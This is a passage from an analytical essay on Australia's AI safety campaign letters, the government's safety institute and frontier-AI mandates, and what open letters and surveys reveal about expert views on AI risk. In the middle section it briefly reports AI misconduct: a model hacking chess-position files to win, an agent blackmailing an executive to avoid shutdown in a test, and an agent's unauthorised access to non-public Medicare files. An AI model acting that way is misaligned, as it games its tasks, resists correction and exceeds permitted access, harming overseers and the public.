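The institute would tell ministers when legislation had fallen behind the technology, and existing regulators would enforce the law. The National AI Plan confirmed this a week later. Its safety chapter, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, made established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and did not propose an AI Act. It also adopted the argument that Australia can't seize AI's economic opportunities if people don't trust AI.

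In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) finally answered the Senate inquiry. It put the institute's funding at $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, and said the institute "will not be a regulator". Weatherall, who gave a slightly lower total, compared the funding with around $11 million a year in Singapore. The Australian institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks, so the competition for resources that worries Miller's side could easily happen inside the institute.

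Charlton gave the fullest account of the government's thinking at a Sydney forum in July 2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, he called safety "the enabler" of AI's benefits and distinguished near-term issues, such as children's safety and automated welfare decisions, from longer-term frontier risks, including AI that spreads dangerous biological knowledge and, above all, misalignment. He wanted policymakers to consider both without letting either crowd out the other.

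His examples came from tests. In one, researchers asked a leading model to beat a strong chess engine. When the model was losing, it hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it chose blackmail in 96% of trials. Charlton stressed that this was a simulation, and that testers were finding such behaviour before it could appear in real use.

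By then, an OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, but the government didn't know. Albanese told reporters in September that this had happened in June (*Press conference*, 2026). Investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information.

On 10 November Albanese announced binding rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the safety institute would do the evaluations.

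Two Monash University academics quoted by The AIMN welcomed the plan but found gaps. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher, argued that reporting lets the government learn of a breach only after it happens. He wanted every agent to have documented limits on what it may do unsupervised, and a rule that it stops when a system denies it access. Geoff Webb, a professor of information technology, wanted the law to make developers and deployers responsible for what their systems do. The government has agreed to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, which would partly achieve this.

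### Which requests the government has met

| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognise catastrophic and existential risks (2023) | Partly met: Charlton has warned of losing control of AI, but did not speak of extinction |
| Address these risks alongside known ones (2023) | Met in stated policy, on a small budget |
| Work with other countries (2023) | Under way: agreements with the British and Canadian institutes |
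| Support safety research (2023) | Under way: projects on alignment and on how AI agents interact |
| Create a safety institute (2024 and 2025) | Met, though it sits inside a government department |
| Pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails (2025) | Proposed for frontier companies, but not yet law |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA orders (2026) | Not among the measures reported in November |

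The proposed mandates are narrower than the Act the signatories wanted. In their 2025 letter, they asked for duties on high-risk AI, which could include a fairly simple system that decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment. Rules for frontier companies would not cover many such systems. The government is drafting a separate framework for automated decisions in its own services, in response to Robodebt.

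### Whether the letters made a difference

The best outside evidence of the campaign's influence is in Pocock's 2024 comments. Just before he recommended funding a safety centre, he quoted Greg Sadler's testimony that Australia needed an institute on the British model. The government later listed that recommendation among those its response addressed. But Sadler was testifying for Good Ancestors, so this shows that a senator listened to the campaign's spokesperson, not that anyone acted on a letter. Husic had already promised the institute three months before Sadler testified.

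The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also called for an institute, and Ayres and Charlton did not mention the letters when they announced it. The letters probably helped keep the government to Husic's promise after he left the ministry, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the business lobby or of pressure from other countries that had signed at Seoul.

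The case for influence is weaker for the November mandates. Ayres received the request for an Act in May 2025, but the plan he helped release that December relied on existing law instead. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* described the mandates as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The breach can't explain everything, because the government had decided to legislate on AI before it learned of it. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, with legislation expected in early 2027. But those standards mainly concerned data centres and artists' rights, and the detailed duties for frontier companies came only after the breach.

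Two overlaps with the 2025 letter are also suggestive. Charlton told the forum that nobody lets aircraft fly without airworthiness certification. The letter made the same comparison, although it is common in arguments about safety rules. He also announced that Paul Salmon, who had signed the letter, would join the institute that month to lead its research on safety science. The government evidently valued Salmon's expertise, but it could have hired him for that whether or not he had signed the letter.

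## What the letters can and cannot show about expert consensus

In its first press release, Australians for AI Safety described the signatories of the 2023 letter as "a cross-section of Australian AI expertise". This is a stronger claim than saying that some experts are worried, because a cross-section would include the field's main groups in roughly their real proportions, and its opinions would be a fair guide to the field's. If nearly everyone in it agreed, that would be evidence of expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among the people qualified to judge a question.

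An open letter can't show whether experts agree. People who disagree with it don't sign, so the list looks unanimous however divided the field is. The campaign's recruitment probably strengthened this self-selection, because the organisers worked through effective altruism and AI safety groups, whose members were already more likely than most AI researchers to worry about a catastrophe. A commenter under *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* wrote that the letter had attracted "a really good spread of AI expertise". That may be true, but people who work on very different topics can still share an opinion.

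Self-selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of progress in AI, probably explain part of the gap, but the audience's answer is still not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think.

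### The missing denominator

An open letter has no sampling frame, the defined list of people from which survey researchers draw their respondents. Readers can count the people who signed, but they don't know how many others could have.

Suppose that Australia has 1,000 AI researchers and 40 people sign a letter. If all 40 are AI researchers, at least 4% of the field agrees with the letter. The other 96% might all agree but never have seen it, or might all think it is nonsense, so the true level of support could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. If 15 of the signatories are actually philosophers or biosecurity specialists, the minimum falls to 2.5%.

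Organisers could narrow this range by publishing how many people they asked. If 40 of the 50 researchers they approached signed, most of them supported the letter. If they approached 800 and got the same 40 signatures, the other 760 either disagreed, didn't care enough to reply or had an employer who discourages public statements. A minister who sees only the 40 names can't tell which happened. Australians for AI Safety (2024) also gave the number of experts who joined its submission but not the number who declined.

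A longer list of signatures doesn't establish expert consensus. The organisers of the Oregon Petition, which began in 1998, asked Americans with science degrees to endorse a statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating. They eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures. But few of the signatories were climate scientists, and if five million Americans had suitable degrees, 31,000 would be about 0.6% of them. Climate scientists broadly agreed that greenhouse gases were warming the planet. Anyone who rejects the Oregon Petition as a measure of scientific opinion should not accept "hundreds" of signatures as one either, though the Australian signatories may still be right about AI.

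### What people mean when they sign

The campaign's letters also committed signatories to different positions. The 2023 letter asked the government to recognise existential risk, so its signatories presumably thought the risk was real, though not necessarily likely. The 2025 letter asked only for an institute and an AI Act. Dazeley signed both, but Salmon and Flew are on record as signing only the second, so it would be a mistake to count their signatures as warnings about extinction.

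Even some of the campaign's early supporters were unsure about the risk. Jenna Ong, a Canberra community organiser whose signature is unconfirmed, told Australians for AI Safety in 2023, "I don't know for sure whether AI is an existential risk", but still wanted common-sense precautions in case it was.

Signatures are harder to interpret when a letter makes several requests, because each person can only sign the whole letter. Of 100 people who sign a letter like the one from 2025, 60 might want the institute and merely tolerate the Act, while the other 40 feel the reverse. Each request would still appear to have 100 supporters.

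Some people who signed the international "pause" letter of March 2023 disagreed with much of it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of getting the six-month pause when they signed, and only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

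These signatories mostly signed because of the effects they hoped the letter would have. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious despite competition, and others wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. They shared the belief that AI development was moving too fast, but this is much more general than what the letter said.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that they heard only from signatories. About a quarter of those they emailed contributed, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews therefore show that some experts sign texts they partly reject, but not how often. This may happen less with the Australian letters, whose requests were milder and easier to accept in full.

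### What a letter can prove

Letters are good evidence that some qualified people hold a view. In 2023 Sadler complained that Husic was dismissing catastrophic and existential harms as "darkly negative". If a minister thinks that no serious Australian researcher worries about such harms, one AI professor's signature is enough to show otherwise, whatever the size of the field.

A letter can also make a view safer to express. A researcher who worries that colleagues will find talk of extinction eccentric risks less by signing fortieth than by signing first. An anonymous survey would record this researcher's opinion but wouldn't help anyone voice it publicly. The commenter under the launch notice also said the letter had given the organisers a way to approach experts and government advisers who were less focused on safety.

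The same social effect makes later signatures weaker evidence. Someone who signs mainly because a respected colleague did is not adding an independent judgement.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Even a real consensus can be mistaken. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria did. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement is good evidence only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He sets three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

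- the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic concepts;
- their view rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way;
- they are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

The letters do not show that there is a consensus, but the conditions still help in judging how much weight the signatories' agreement deserves. The signatories come from different professions, which makes the group more diverse but makes shared standards harder to reach. Ord uses rough probabilities to reason about events that have never happened, while researchers in Salmon's field study real accidents. Both can want a safety institute without agreeing on how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

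The evidence is also more varied for some claims than for others. Company tests, outside experiments and real break-ins all suggest that frontier AI can do dangerous things. Estimates of the chance of extinction depend much more on argument. The second condition therefore supports the view that governments should test frontier models more than it supports any particular estimate of existential risk.

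Boaz Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary case in which many kinds of study find that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The funding then explains the studies' agreement better than the harmlessness of passive smoking does. There is no sign that money explains agreement among the campaign's signatories, but recruitment through a single network could explain part of it. A signature from someone with no connection to the organisers is therefore better evidence of consensus than one from another member of a group that already campaigns on AI risk.

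Experts sometimes hide their disagreements to appear united. Boaz Miller cites a 1956 American report on atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Campaigners have a similar incentive, since ministers find it easier to ignore a divided group. But there is no evidence that the Australian signatories hid disagreements.

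### What surveys and forecasts have found

Several studies have asked experts directly for their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, surveyed specialists in AI risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported a range from forecasters with good track records. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers experts, skilled forecasters and the public.

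| Source | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | Chance of each of 24 risks causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards | At least 10% for 18 risks; the highest was 21.5% |
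| Noetel, January 2026 | Forecasters with records in prediction tournaments | Catastrophic risk from AI by 2100 | 2% to 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than US$100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They note that tournament forecasters gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030.

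The financial threshold is fairly easy to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, and the specialists may not have added losses across years. Still, a catastrophe in this study need not kill anyone. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) mentioned deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) shortened this to harm that "could kill millions".

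MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the risks overlap. Eighteen risks of at least 10% would add up to at least 180%, which is impossible as a probability.

#### How far to trust the researchers' survey

The survey of AI researchers is the best guide to the field as a whole, although it has weaknesses. AI Impacts, which ran it, emailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was negligible, the researchers who gave at least a 10% chance would make up only about 6% to 8% of the whole list. But AI Impacts chose whom to invite without knowing their opinions. It also compared reply rates across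 groups, which an open letter's organisers can't do, and found that most were similar.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two questions are very similar. Estimates of extinction risk could easily be just as sensitive to wording.

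The survey is also three years old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used it in November 2026 as the human baseline for the models' answers. In the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Simon Coghlan and Shaanan Cohney write that AI's growing abilities have surpassed even expert expectations, so the researchers surveyed might answer differently now.

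Coghlan and Cohney call the world's experts "uncertain and divided", which fits the survey. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks should have a higher priority, which the first Australian letter also asked for. The survey therefore supports that request much better than it supports the idea that experts agree on the size of the danger.

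#### Signatories among the survey researchers

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research, and they rated only risks they knew about. These rules are much stricter than those for signing an open letter. But people could nominate themselves through a public form, and the researchers accept that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

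The study also has links to the campaign. Saeri and Noetel, two of its lead researchers, signed the letter about synthetic DNA a month before the study came out, and Saeri had been a contact for the first letter. Sadler and Salmon are among the study's listed authors, many of whom served on the expert panel.

Two panellists, Sadler and Salmon, could not have changed the results much. About 120 people had the expertise to rate dangerous capabilities, the risk estimated at 21.5%. If both were in that group and answered 100%, removing them would lower the average to about 20%. It matters more that the whole panel worked on AI risk. The researchers have published their data, so others can test how much the results depend on any group of respondents.

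Noetel doesn't name the tournaments behind his range of 2% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do, so it matters whether both ends of the range come from people with proven records. The Forecasting Research Institute's range is similar, but its two figures apply to different scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress, so they don't mark the limits of expert disagreement.

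None of these studies surveyed Australian AI researchers as a group. The Delphi panel included 15 people from Oceania, too few to represent the profession. A proper survey could be small. In the imaginary field of 1,000, replies from a random sample of 200 would usually be enough to estimate support for a letter to within about seven percentage points.

### The campaign's "10–50%" figure

When the government announced its safety institute in November 2025, Australians for AI Safety wrote that leading AI researchers "estimate a 10–50% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The release did not cite a source, define "catastrophic outcomes" or give a time period, and the origin of the figure remains unclear.

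It resembles well-known researchers' personal estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano at 46%. It also lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Dan Hendrycks at above 80%, so the range depends on which researchers count as leading. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that not everyone who gives such a number means literal extinction.

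The range is too high to describe AI researchers in general if "catastrophic" means something like extinction. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, and between 49% and 62% of respondents gave outcomes that bad a probability below 10%. Noetel, an ally of the campaign, gave a lower range two months later, putting the estimates of AI researchers and company chief executives at 2% to 25%. The campaign's figure fits the Delphi results better, but those come from specialists in AI risk and include purely financial disasters.

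More researchers have since given estimates within or above the 10–50% range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are still individuals who chose to speak publicly. The campaign could accurately have written that *some* leading researchers estimate 10–50%.
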